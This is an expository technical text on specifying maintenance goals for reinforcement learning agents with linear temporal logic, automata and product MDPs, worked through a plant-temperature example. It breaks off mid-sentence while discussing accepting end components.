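# Temporal-Logic Specifications and Reward Machines for Goals That Must Be Maintained

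## Maintenance goals and the decision processes behind them

A maintenance goal is a goal of keeping some condition true, or of making it true again when it fails. An achievement goal, by contrast, ends as soon as the agent reaches a certain state. Delivering a parcel is an achievement goal, while keeping a cold store cold is a maintenance goal because the refrigeration unit's work never ends. Engineers can specify a maintenance goal for a machine in two ways. They can write it in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on infinite sequences of states. Or they can turn it into a reward, a number that a reinforcement learning agent receives at every step. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error to make its total reward large. Translating a temporal-logic formula into a reward is harder than it looks, particularly when the goal has no end.

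Suppose a plant's controller acts once a minute, and its operator cares about three propositions, each true or false at any given minute. The proposition *band* is true when the temperature is within the setpoint band, *check* is true in any minute when the controller inspects the temperature sensor, and *dmg* is true from the moment the plant suffers permanent damage. The operator wants *band* to hold, *check* to be true again and again, and *dmg* never to become true. All three are persistent objectives, a general term for goals without an end.

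### Touching the setpoint and staying there

Suppose the designer gives the controller the goal state "temperature in the band". The controller meets this goal the first time the temperature enters the band, even if it keeps heating at full power and the temperature rises out through the top. Reaching the goal state once is enough for some tasks. *A tale of two goals* (2025) contrasts a maze, where the task ends as soon as the agent arrives, with pole balancing, where the pole has to stay at equilibrium until the episode ends.

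*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) measures both whether simulated robots reach a goal and how long they stay there. It scores each policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) over episodes of 1,000 steps. Success rate is the probability that the agent enters the goal region at least once, and goal occupancy is the expected number of steps it spends there. A policy that passes through the region quickly can have a high success rate but a goal occupancy close to zero.

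The method they set out to improve trains the agent on its first-hitting time T, the number of steps before it first enters the goal region. It values an action by

$$Q = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(T > t),$$

where γ is a number below 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. The underlying reward is −1 for every step outside the region, which looks as if it would punish drifting away just as much as arriving late. But the formula assumes that the episode stops on arrival, and after that there are no steps left to punish. Optimal control theory has a name for the typical result, bang-bang control: the controls sit at their extremes, and the agent has no incentive to slow down or stay. In the experiments a simulated humanoid lunged at its target and fell over on arrival.

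As a remedy, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues count the goal as hit only after k consecutive steps inside the region. Writing T_k for this stricter hitting time and H for the length of an episode, they prove that

$$\text{goal occupancy} \;\ge\; (1-p)\,\bigl(H - \mathbb{E}[\min(T_k, H)]\bigr),$$

where p is the largest probability, over all steps, of finding the agent outside the region after it has completed such a stretch. With H = 1,000, an average hitting time of 200 and p = 0.1, the agent spends at least 720 steps at the goal. With p = 0.6 the guarantee drops to 320. The remedy mattered most for bodies that are hard to keep still. The humanoid and an arm-pushing task needed k above 1 before deeper networks brought higher occupancy, while a four-legged "ant" in a maze did well on both measures with k = 1.

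This is still only a partial fix, because an agent can finish staying for k steps, and the objective doesn't directly limit p, the chance of being outside afterwards. The experiments suggest that p falls as the agent learns to shorten T_k, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

An agent's training experience can also affect whether it stays at a goal after reaching it. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared two versions of one method on a task in which a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. The first version always headed for the final goal during training. It reached the goal in 69% of test episodes, but after first getting there it spent only 39% of the remaining steps in the goal region. The second version trained on intermediate targets, each of which stayed fixed for 25 steps.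 It reached the goal in only 48% of episodes but then stayed for 66% of the remaining steps. It also spent more total time near the goal, 281 steps compared with 247, although the confidence intervals overlap, with five training runs per version. They attribute the longer stays to the fact that 25 steps often leave time to arrive and wait, so the training data include examples of holding a position.

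### Repairing a condition and protecting it

Researchers who program software agents distinguished achievement goals from maintenance goals well before the robot experiments. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) treat a goal as a set of preferred histories of the whole system that the agent works to bring about. An achievement goal is the set of histories in which a condition holds at some point, and a maintenance goal is the set in which it holds throughout. They also describe a milder kind, the reactive maintenance goal, where "the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them".

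Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, describe how a maintenance goal runs inside a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that keeps explicit beliefs and goals and picks its actions from a library of plans. Once the designer's trigger condition holds, the goal enters a monitoring state, which achievement goals don't have, and the agent watches the condition to be maintained. In the reactive case, the agent comes to believe that this condition is false and adopts a recovery goal. Their example is recharging a battery when the charge drops below some level. In the proactive case, the condition still holds but a look-ahead mechanism predicts that it will fail, so the agent adopts a preventive goal, such as cutting back its activity to save charge. Recovery and preventive goals are both ordinary achievement goals. When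 one succeeds, the agent drops it and the maintenance goal goes back to monitoring. This cycle can repeat until a separate condition marks the maintenance goal as irrelevant or failed.

Reactive maintenance goals are easier to build. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) reports that almost all BDI platforms at the time supported no other kind of maintenance goal. Verifying agents with reactive maintenance goals also takes less computation than verifying agents with achievement goals. With achievement goals, the paper's procedure for checking what a group of agents can bring about takes time exponential in the number of agents and goals, because it has to track which goals each agent has already achieved and dropped. With reactive maintenance goals it takes polynomial time, probably because whether such a goal is active depends only on whether its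 condition holds now, so there is no history to store.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, tested reactive and proactive agents on a simulated Mars rover that visits random cells of a 20 × 20 grid. Each move uses one unit of a 40-unit battery, and the charging depot is at the centre. The reactive rover had to keep its charge above 20, roughly what it needs to return from the farthest corner. The proactive rover had to keep only enough to return from its current position. Both reached all their targets, but the proactive rover used less energy under both scheduling methods tested. A designer who can't predict violations has to set the threshold for the worst case, so the rover must keep that reserve even when it is next to the depot.

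In the plant, *band* can be handled reactively or proactively, because the controller can bring the temperature back if it leaves the range. *Dmg* can't be handled reactively, because it can't be undone once it is true. A reactive design can at most maintain a substitute condition with a safety margin, such as "pressure below 80% of the rated limit", and restore that condition when it fails. Whether a failure can be repaired will matter more than the reactive–proactive distinction.

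Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, argue that the control theorist's notion of stability is too strict for many useful systems. Stability in their sense requires the system to reach a good state in finitely many steps, and to keep returning to good states forever, whatever outside events occur. Their weaker notion, k-maintainability, requires a controller that gets the system from any state it might be in to a good state within k steps, provided nothing interferes during those steps. Their main example is a database with rules that repair inconsistencies after each update. Under a continuous stream of updates, the rules may never restore consistency, even though they are good rules. Similarly, a plant that is 5-maintainable with respect to *band* returns to the band within five minutes if nothing interferes. If someone opens the furnace door every four minutes, the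 plant may never get back to the band, but it is still 5-maintainable.

### Runs, policies and two ways of adding up rewards

To say anything exact about a learning controller we need a model of the environment that includes chance. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

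$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, s_0, P),$$

with a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state s₀, and a function P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability depends on nothing earlier than s. For the plant, the state has to include the temperature, whether the last action was an inspection, and a damage bit. P(s, a, s′) is zero whenever s is damaged and s′ is not.

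A run is an infinite alternation of states and actions,

$$\zeta = s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 s_2 \ldots$$

A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. A run of the plant yields a sequence of these labels, which might begin {*band*}, {*band*, *check*}, {}. The empty set represents a minute out of band with no inspection and no damage.

A policy maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action:

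$$\pi : s_0 a_0 \ldots s_t \;\mapsto\; \text{a distribution over } A.$$

A positional policy chooses each action based only on the current state. The policy "Inspect the sensor if the last ten minutes contain no inspection" is not positional for the plant as described, but it becomes positional if the designer adds a ten-minute counter to the state. A policy and P together determine the probability of each set of runs.

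This model includes the probabilities of outside disturbances in P instead of representing them separately, which changes how stability and maintainability compare. Suppose the plant is 5-maintainable and a disturbance occurs each minute with probability 0.2, independently of the other minutes. A given five-minute window is free of disturbances with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With probability 1, such windows keep occurring forever, and the plant keeps returning to the band. If an adversary timed the disturbances, maintainability, the weaker notion, would guarantee a return only when the adversary left five minutes undisturbed.

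Now let the controller receive a reward rᵢ at step i. The discounted return of a run is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

and the value of a policy is the expectation of this sum over its runs. The limit-average reward of a policy is

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\right],$$

the long-run reward per step. (The lim inf is there because the averages of some policies never settle. It takes the lowest level to which they keep returning.) Suppose the plant pays 1 for every minute in the band and 0 otherwise, and compare two controllers:

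| Controller | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the band for minutes 0–4, never again | 4.10 | 4.90 | 0 |
| Out of the band for minutes 0–9, in it ever after | 3.49 | 90.44 | 1 |

At γ = 0.9, the controller that permanently loses the setpoint scores higher, but the order reverses at about γ = 0.908. The limit average ranks these two controllers as an operator would, but it ignores early behavior, so a controller that spends its first year outside the band and then stays inside it forever also scores 1.

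When the goal is a condition on runs, the designer instead specifies a set of acceptable label sequences. A policy's value is then its satisfaction probability, the probability that its run produces one of these sequences. This value does not depend on a discount factor. Both controllers in the table score 0 under the condition "the plant is in the band at every minute". The first scores 0 and the second scores 1 under "from some minute on, the plant is always in the band".

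Alur and colleagues give good reasons for preferring such conditions. The conditions describe behaviour as a whole more naturally ("always avoid obstacles"), and someone can check a finished policy against them without knowing how it was trained. When the designer knows P, existing synthesis algorithms can directly compute a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability. A learner doesn't know P, but it can reset the plant, or a simulator of it, to the initial state, take an action and see which state comes next. The standard learning algorithms also need a reward at each step.

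A designer may be able to give a learning agent "hold the setpoint" directly as a condition on runs, or may have to turn the goal into a reward added up over time. If a reward is needed, the designer must choose it before anyone knows the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities turn out to be, a policy that maximises the reward must also maximise the probability of satisfying the condition.

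## Stating persistent conditions in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) comes from program verification, which means proving that a program does what its designer intended. In the 1970s most such proofs concerned programs that read an input, compute and halt. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that this ignores operating systems and real-time programs, which normally don't halt. He reduced correctness for both kinds of program to two notions, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout every execution, for example that two processes are never in their critical sections (code that only one of them may run at a time) simultaneously. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows, for example that an operating system grants every request. In the plant, "never damaged" is an invariance,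 and "the temperature comes back whenever it leaves the band" is an eventuality.

Pnueli wrote these conditions with two operators, F ("it will be") and G ("henceforth always"), rather than explicit clock times. The operators order events without specifying when they happen. He set aside how soon a system responds, such as whether it takes 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. This omission matters for maintenance goals because a plant's operator usually cares how soon the temperature returns to normal.

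### Four operators

Later versions of the logic add X ("next") and U ("until"). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the grammar as

$$\varphi ::= a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid \varphi\vee\varphi \mid \mathsf{X}\varphi \mid \mathsf{G}\varphi \mid \mathsf{F}\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi,$$

where a is a proposition such as *band*. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and p → q ("if p then q") is short for ¬p ∨ q.

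A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of labels w = w[0] w[1] w[2] …, where w[i] is the set of propositions that hold at minute i. Write w[i:] for the part of the sequence that starts at minute i, and w ⊨ φ for "w satisfies φ". Then

$$\begin{aligned}
w \models a &\iff a \in w[0],\\
w \models \mathsf{X}\varphi &\iff w[1{:}] \models \varphi,\\
w \models \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi &\iff \text{for some } j \ge 0,\; w[j{:}] \models \psi \text{ and } w[k{:}] \models \varphi \text{ for all } k < j.
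\end{aligned}$$

The other two operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for *true* U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails. As an example of U, the formula ¬*band* U *check* means that the controller inspects the sensor at some minute and that the temperature stays out of the band until then. If the controller never inspects the sensor, the formula is false, even if the temperature never enters the band.

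The definition of U allows j = 0, so the present counts as part of the future, and F *band* is true whenever *band* is true now.

The operators become more interesting in combination. Unfolding the definitions gives

$$\begin{aligned}
w \models \mathsf{GF}\,p &\iff \text{for every } i \text{ there is a } j \ge i \text{ with } p \in w[j],\\
w \models \mathsf{FG}\,p &\iff \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } p \in w[j] \text{ for every } j \ge i.
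\end{aligned}$$

GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that p fails only finitely often.

### The plant's goals as formulas

The table gives five formulas for the plant, each with one run that satisfies it and one that violates it. Each digit in a run represents one minute and is 1 if the proposition named in the formula is true in that minute, or 0 if it is false. Digits in parentheses repeat forever.

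| Formula | Satisfying run | Violating run |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬*dmg* | (0) | 0 0 0 (1) |
| GF *check* | (0 0 1) | 1 1 1 (0) |
| FG *band* | 0 0 0 1 0 (1) | (1 1 1 0) |
| G(¬*band* → F *band*) | (0 0 0 1) | 1 1 1 (0) |
| *band* again within 5 steps, always | (1 0 0 0 0 0) | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 (1) |

G ¬*dmg* permits any behaviour except damage. After a single violation, no later behaviour can satisfy the formula. That suits damage, which is permanent anyway. The same form would suit the temperature badly, because a plant that starts cold violates G *band* at minute 0, and so does one that holds its setpoint for thirty years except for a single minute.

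GF *check* requires infinitely many inspections but sets no limit on the gaps between them. A controller that inspects the sensor at minutes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies the formula. But after the twentieth inspection, it waits 524,288 minutes (364 days) before the next one, and then about two years before the one after that.

FG *band* holds exactly when the temperature eventually enters the band and stays there. Before that, it may stay outside the band for any finite time, or enter and leave it any finite number of times. A plant that drifts out for one minute in every four, forever, violates the formula.

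The repair goal G(¬*band* → F *band*) is a weaker reactive maintenance goal than it looks, because it is equivalent to GF *band*. At any minute, either *band* is true, so F *band* is also true, or *band* is false and the formula requires F *band*. F *band* must therefore hold at every minute, which is GF *band*. The doubling schedule also satisfies this formula. A plant that is in the band only at minutes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on always returns to it, but spends only 20 of its first million minutes there.

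A deadline rules out such runs. "Back in the band within k steps" is

$$\mathsf{G}\bigl(\neg band \rightarrow (\mathsf{X}\,band \vee \mathsf{XX}\,band \vee \dots \vee \mathsf{X}^k\,band)\bigr),$$

where X^k stands for k copies of X. With k = 5 the temperature may stay out for five minutes at a stretch but not six. This still permits a plant that is in the band for only one minute in six. The formula also grows with the deadline, since plain LTL has no way to count: Yang and colleagues note that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms.

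Neither the deadline nor FG *band* implies the other. The last violating run in the table breaks the deadline once and then holds the setpoint forever, so it satisfies FG *band*. The run that leaves the band every fourth minute meets the deadline but violates FG *band*. The deadline is also stricter than the 5-maintainability of Nakamura and colleagues, which allows a controller to miss the deadline if something interrupts its recovery.

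A specification can omit something the designer took for granted even if each of its formulas is correct. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, give the example of a specification that forbids two processes from being in their critical sections at the same time but doesn't require that a waiting process ever gets in. A program that never lets either process in satisfies it. Likewise, a controller that never lights the furnace satisfies G ¬*dmg*, assuming that cold doesn't damage the plant. Manna and Pnueli recommend using the types of property as a checklist, asking for each type whether the system needs such a property and whether the specification already includes one.

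### Which records can refute a formula

Manna and Pnueli classify properties by how many of a run's finite prefixes must belong to a chosen set of good prefixes. A finite prefix is the record of the run up to some minute, and the good ones might be, for example, those that end with the temperature in the band. A safety property requires every prefix to be good, which in this example gives G *band*. A guarantee property requires at least one good prefix (F *band*), a recurrence property requires infinitely many (GF *band*), and a persistence property requires all but finitely many prefixes to be good (FG *band*).

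"Persistence" is an awkward name beside the broader term "persistent objective". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses "stability" for "eventually always", hence the term stability condition for FG p. (The stability that Nakamura and colleagues describe, in which a system keeps returning to good states, is closer to GF p.)

Two more classes complete the picture for the plant. A property is finitary if some fixed number H of steps always settles it. Reactivity, the widest class, contains all logical combinations of recurrence and persistence properties. (There is also a class called obligation, for combinations of safety and guarantee such as F *band* ∧ G ¬*dmg*.) The classes differ in the evidence that could refute or confirm a typical member:

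| Class | Example | What refutes it | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | *band* ∧ X *band* | The first H minutes (here 2) | The first H minutes |
| Safety | G ¬*dmg* | A finite record that contains damage | Only the whole infinite run |
| Guarantee | F *band* | Only a whole run outside the band | A finite record that reaches the band |
| Recurrence | GF *check* | An endless stretch without inspections | Only the whole infinite run |
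| Persistence | FG *band* | Excursions that recur without end | Only the whole infinite run |
| Reactivity | GF *check* ∧ FG *band* | An endless stretch without inspections, or endless excursions | Only the whole infinite run |

No finite record can confirm or refute GF *check*. However long the record is, the run satisfies the formula if the controller inspects the sensor every minute from then on, and violates it if the controller never inspects the sensor again. An engineer who watches the plant for ten years and sees no inspection has good reason to complain, but hasn't seen a violation of GF *check*. The same argument works for FG *band*.

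This argument uses only the labels. Someone who also knows how the plant works may be able to settle more. For example, if damage shuts the furnace down permanently, a record that ends in damage refutes FG *band*. With a model of the plant, one can also prove an invariant that no amount of observation could confirm. Pnueli does this by induction, showing that the property holds in the initial state and that every possible step preserves it. To prove an eventuality, one shows instead that some measure of the distance to the desired event keeps shrinking.

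The repair goal is a recurrence property without a deadline, but a five-minute deadline makes it a safety property, because a record of six consecutive minutes outside the band is enough to show a violation. The designer can likewise replace GF *check* with "an inspection in every hour". Manna and Pnueli show that the conjunction of two safety properties is also a safety property, so no damage, timely repair and hourly inspection can be combined into one condition that a monitor can check as the plant runs. However, the designer has to know which deadlines are achievable.

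Published specification patterns show the same tendency. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, from the documentation of the temporal-logic software library Spot, classifies 55 LTL patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. It puts each pattern in the narrowest class that fits. Of the 55, 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties, two are obligations, two are reactivity properties, one is a guarantee, and only one is a persistence property. The narrowest class matters because the classes overlap. Every safety property is also a recurrence property, so belonging to the recurrence class doesn't by itself mean that finite records are useless. These counts don't measure how often engineers use each pattern.

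Familiar control problems also fall into different classes. Yang and colleagues write Cart-Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, as G *up*, and Pendulum-Swing-Up as FG *up*. The pole starts upright, so the agent can keep it there from the first step. A pendulum that starts hanging down would violate G *up* before the agent had acted, and the agent may need several swings to raise it. FG *up* permits those swings and any finite number of later falls and recoveries. Mountain-Car, in which a car must reach a goal, is F *goal*. A simulated humanoid that lunges into the goal region and then falls over outside it has satisfied F *goal*, but it violates FG *goal* if it never gets up.

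*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines its class of goals using "next", "eventually" and "now", but not "always".

### Satisfaction probability

When the condition on runs is a formula φ, the satisfaction probability of a policy π is

$$V^{\pi}_{\varphi} = \Pr\bigl(L(\zeta) \models \varphi\bigr),$$

where ζ is a run that π produces and L(ζ) is its sequence of labels. An optimal policy makes this probability as large as possible. Every run counts as either 1 or 0. Under G ¬*dmg*, damage in the third minute and damage in the thirtieth year are equally bad, and under FG *band* it makes no difference whether the plant settles in ten minutes or in ten years.

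The same controller can therefore score 1 or 0 depending on the formula. Suppose that in the earlier plant, where a disturbance strikes each minute with probability 0.2, every disturbance knocks the temperature out of the band, no action prevents this, and the controller needs five undisturbed minutes to bring the temperature back. Under GF *band* the controller scores 1, because stretches of five undisturbed minutes keep occurring forever. Under FG *band* it scores 0, because disturbances also keep occurring forever. It also scores 0 under the five-minute deadline, because eventually a second disturbance strikes during a recovery and keeps the temperature out of the band for more than five minutes. Every other policy also scores 0 under FG *band*, so that formula can't be used to choose between policies here.

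The designer can join several goals into one formula, such as

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg dmg \;\wedge\; \mathsf{GF}\,check \;\wedge\; \mathsf{FG}\,band,$$

and maximise the probability that all of them hold. If a policy satisfies each of the three with probability 0.99, it satisfies the conjunction with probability at least 0.97, since the chances of failure add up to at most 0.03. But joining the goals ties their fates together. Once the plant suffers damage, every continuation violates the conjunction and scores 0. The objective then gives the controller no reason to go on holding the temperature, or to keep the damage from getting worse.

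### What happens when the run ends

Training runs are usually finite. A trainer resets the simulator after, say, 1,000 steps and starts a new episode. Several of the formulas mean something different when we evaluate them unchanged on each episode.

De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* examines LTLf, the version of the logic for finite sequences. The syntax is the same, but time runs from position 0 to a final position, *last*. G p now means that p holds through the end of the sequence, and F p means that p holds at some point at or before the end. X p is false at the final position because there is no next step.

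Under this reading, GF p is true exactly when p holds at the last step. GF p requires F p to hold at every position, including the last, where F p holds only if p does. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, F p holds at every position. FG p reduces to the same condition. If p holds from some position until the end, it holds at the last step, and if it holds at the last step, then that step is a position from which it holds until the end. As De Giacomo and Vardi point out, recurrence and stability, which are different goals on infinite runs, become the same goal.

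Suppose a trainer scores 1,000-minute episodes of the plant by FG *band* under these rules. A controller that holds the temperature in the band for 999 minutes and drifts out in the last one fails, while one that leaves the plant cold for 999 minutes and reaches the band in the last one passes. An agent can earn the reward for GF *check* with a single inspection in the final minute, so if all episodes have the same length and the agent can see the clock, it has no reason to inspect the sensor any earlier. Even G ¬*dmg* guarantees less, because a controller can satisfy it while letting the pressure build up until the plant would burst just after minute 1,000.

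Treating the episode as the start of an infinite run doesn't solve the problem by itself. Manna and Pnueli suggest extending a terminating program's finite run by repeating its last state, or a dummy event, forever. Repeating the last state makes GF p and FG p depend on that state alone, as in LTLf. If p is false for the dummy event, no finite run extended with it can satisfy either formula.

De Giacomo and Vardi observe that G(ψ → F φ) keeps an interesting meaning on finite sequences: whenever ψ holds, φ must hold at that step or a later one. For example, G(*alarm* → F *check*) requires an inspection of the plant at or after the last alarm of the episode, though one inspection can answer a hundred alarms. The repair goal G(¬*band* → F *band*) has the same form, but it is also just a condition on the last step, because a plant that is out of the band then has no time left to return.

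The deadline formula means almost the same thing in a finite episode as in an infinite run. Six consecutive minutes outside the band violate it in both. The two readings differ only when an excursion is still open at the end of the episode, which LTLf counts as a violation even if the excursion began a minute earlier. With a fixed episode length, every formula becomes finitary, which makes learning with guarantees far easier, but a policy that satisfies the formula in every episode may still fail it in a plant that runs without resets.

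## From formula to automaton to product process

A controller has to choose its next action from a finite record, while a formula such as GF *check* concerns the whole infinite run. The controller therefore needs a finite summary of the record that keeps everything relevant to the formula. An automaton provides one. It is a machine with finitely many states that reads a run's labels one at a time, and its current state is the summary. In symbols,

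$$\mathcal{D} = (Q, \Sigma, q_0, \delta, F),$$

where Q is the set of states, Σ is the set of possible labels, q₀ is the starting state, and δ(q, σ) is the state that follows q when the automaton reads the label σ. F is a set of accepting states. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite sequence if at least one state in F occurs infinitely often. A set of sequences is ω-regular if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly those sequences, and every LTL formula describes such a set.

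### Damage and inspections

Two states are enough for G ¬*dmg*, and two for GF *check*.

| Formula | State | Next state | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬*dmg* | safe | broken if the label contains *dmg*, otherwise safe | yes |
| G ¬*dmg* | broken | broken | no |
| GF *check* | idle | inspected if the label contains *check*, otherwise idle | no |
| GF *check* | inspected | inspected if the label contains *check*, otherwise idle | yes |

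The state "broken" is a rejecting sink. No label leads out of it, so after a single minute of damage the automaton never returns to an accepting state. An engineer could run this automaton alongside the plant as a monitor and raise an alarm when it enters the sink.

The automaton for GF *check* has no sink. It is in the state "inspected" exactly when the label it has just read contains *check*, so it visits that state infinitely often if and only if the inspections never stop.

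### Why FG *band* is harder

The same design, with an accepting state "in" and a non-accepting state "out", recognises GF *band*, not FG *band*. It accepts the run (1 1 1 0), in which the temperature leaves the band every fourth minute, because "in" still occurs infinitely often.

Adding states doesn't help. Suppose some deterministic Büchi automaton recognised FG *band*. A run that is always in the band satisfies the formula, so the automaton reaches an accepting state after finitely many minutes. If we cut the run there, insert one minute out of the band, and continue in the band forever, the new run also satisfies the formula, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again after the excursion. We can cut the run at that point, insert another excursion, and repeat this indefinitely.

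In the limit, this produces a run with infinitely many excursions and infinitely many visits to accepting states. The automaton accepts this run even though the run violates FG *band*, which is a contradiction. The argument depends on determinism. A deterministic automaton passes through the same states whenever it reads the same record, so extending the run does not change the earlier accepting visits.

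One remedy is to change the acceptance condition so that the two-state automaton with "in" and "out" accepts exactly when "out" occurs only finitely often. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) defines this as the co-Büchi condition. Deterministic co-Büchi automata can recognise FG *band* but not GF *check*, the reverse of deterministic Büchi automata.

A Rabin automaton combines both conditions. It has a list of pairs (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of sets of states, and it accepts if, for at least one pair, some state in Aᵢ occurs infinitely often and every state in Rᵢ occurs only finitely often. The plant's full specification, G ¬*dmg* ∧ GF *check* ∧ FG *band*, needs only one pair. A contains the states reached by an inspection within the band, and R contains the states reached outside the band and the sink for damage. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise every ω-regular set.

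A Rabin condition is harder than a Büchi condition to turn into rewards for a learner. For a Büchi condition, a natural choice is to reward visits to accepting states. Under a Rabin condition, any finite number of visits to R is harmless but infinitely many cause failure, and no fixed penalty per visit expresses that. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) note in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* that earlier learning methods based on Rabin automata could fail to find a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1, even when one existed.

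### Letting the agent declare the last excursion

The other remedy keeps Büchi acceptance and gives up some determinism. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a sequence if at least one series of choices visits accepting states infinitely often. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) allows these choices only before the first accepting visit. In its most common form, it has two deterministic parts, and the only choice is when to jump from the initial part to the accepting part, and to which state. The jump, called an ε-transition, reads no label. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that LDBAs can still recognise everything that general Büchi automata can.

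For FG *band*, the LDBA has three states. It starts in "waiting" and stays there whatever label it reads, but at any time it may jump to "holding", the accepting state. It stays in "holding" as long as the labels contain *band*, and the first label without *band* sends it to "failed", a rejecting sink. If a run satisfies FG *band*, the automaton can jump after the last label without *band* and stay in "holding" forever, whereas if the run violates the formula, every jump ends in "failed".

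When a learning agent controls the plant, the agent makes this choice. It has an extra action, which amounts to declaring "from now on, always in band". This action changes only the automaton's state, not the furnace's, and the agent can't undo it.

An agent has to make the automaton's choices from the past alone, while the definition of acceptance lets them depend on the whole future. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, describe an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters *a* and *b*, but whose choices require predicting each letter in advance. If a fair coin picks the letters, every sequence satisfies the condition, but the agent's probability of predicting correctly forever is 0. They call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance that an agent can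 achieve by choosing step by step equals the best probability of satisfying the condition.

Deterministic automata are good for MDPs because they have no nondeterministic choices to resolve. The usual translations from LTL also produce LDBAs with this property, but not every LDBA has it. For example, an LDBA can accept every sequence but require the agent to predict the next coin toss when it makes the automaton's single jump. The agent can delay the jump as long as it likes, but its prediction will still be wrong half the time.

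The FG *band* automaton avoids this problem. In a finite MDP, a policy with finite memory eventually settles into a set of situations it keeps revisiting. If any of them is out of the band, the formula fails whether or not the agent declares. If all of them are in the band, the agent can declare as soon as it arrives without reducing its chance of satisfying the formula.

### The product MDP

The product MDP pairs each state of the environment with each state of the automaton, so that one process tracks both. From a pair (s, q), an ordinary action a leads to

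$$P^{\times}\bigl((s,q),\,a,\,(s',q')\bigr) =
\begin{cases}
P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s)),\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

The environment moves at random as before, and the automaton reads the label of the state the environment is leaving. A declaration moves (s, q) to (s, q′) with probability 1 if the automaton allows a jump from q to q′. A pair is accepting if its automaton state is accepting.

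For an example small enough to write out, give the plant a furnace door that the controller can lock. The plant has four states: *cold*, *warm* (in the band, door unlocked), *locked* (in the band, door locked) and *damaged*. Once the door is locked, nothing disturbs the temperature. Before that, each attempt to lock it succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise a disturbance knocks the temperature out of the band. From *cold* the controller can heat gently, which is slow, or at full power, which is more likely to cause damage. A damaged plant stays out of the band forever. With the automaton for FG *band*, the product has 4 × 3 = 12 states:

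| Product state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (cold, waiting) | heat gently | (warm, waiting) 0.5; (cold, waiting) 0.49; (damaged, waiting) 0.01 |
| | full power | (warm, waiting) 0.95; (damaged, waiting) 0.05 |
| | declare | (cold, holding) |
| (warm, waiting) | lock door | (locked, waiting) 0.8; (cold, waiting) 0.2 |
| | declare | (warm, holding) |
| (locked, waiting) | carry on | (locked, waiting) |
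| | declare | (locked, holding) |
| (damaged, waiting) | carry on | (damaged, waiting) |
| | declare | (damaged, holding) |
| (cold, holding) | any | a "failed" state |
| (warm, holding) | lock door | (locked, holding) 0.8; (cold, holding) 0.2 |
| (locked, holding) | carry on | (locked, holding) |
| (damaged, holding) | any | a "failed" state |
| the four "failed" states | any | a "failed" state |

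The product turns a condition on whole histories into a condition on states, which is that the process must visit "holding" infinitely often. A positional policy on the product can therefore meet the specification even when a positional policy on the plant might not. To apply that policy to the real plant, the agent has to run the automaton alongside it and use the automaton's state as memory.

### Accepting end components

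An end component is a part of the product in which an agent can stay forever. Formally, it is a set T of product states and a set Act(v) of permitted actions for each state v in T, such that no permitted action can lead out of T and every state in T can be reached from every other through permitted actions. Under Büchi acceptance, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. Under Rabin acceptance, it is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from Aᵢ and none from Rᵢ.

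The plant's product has five end components, each a single state: (locked, waiting), (damaged, waiting), (locked, failed), (damaged, failed), and (locked, holding). Only (locked, holding) is accepting. In (locked, waiting), the temperature stays in the band forever, but the run is not accepted because the agent never declares.

The central fact of probabilistic model checking, the field that computes such probabilities for a known MDP, is that

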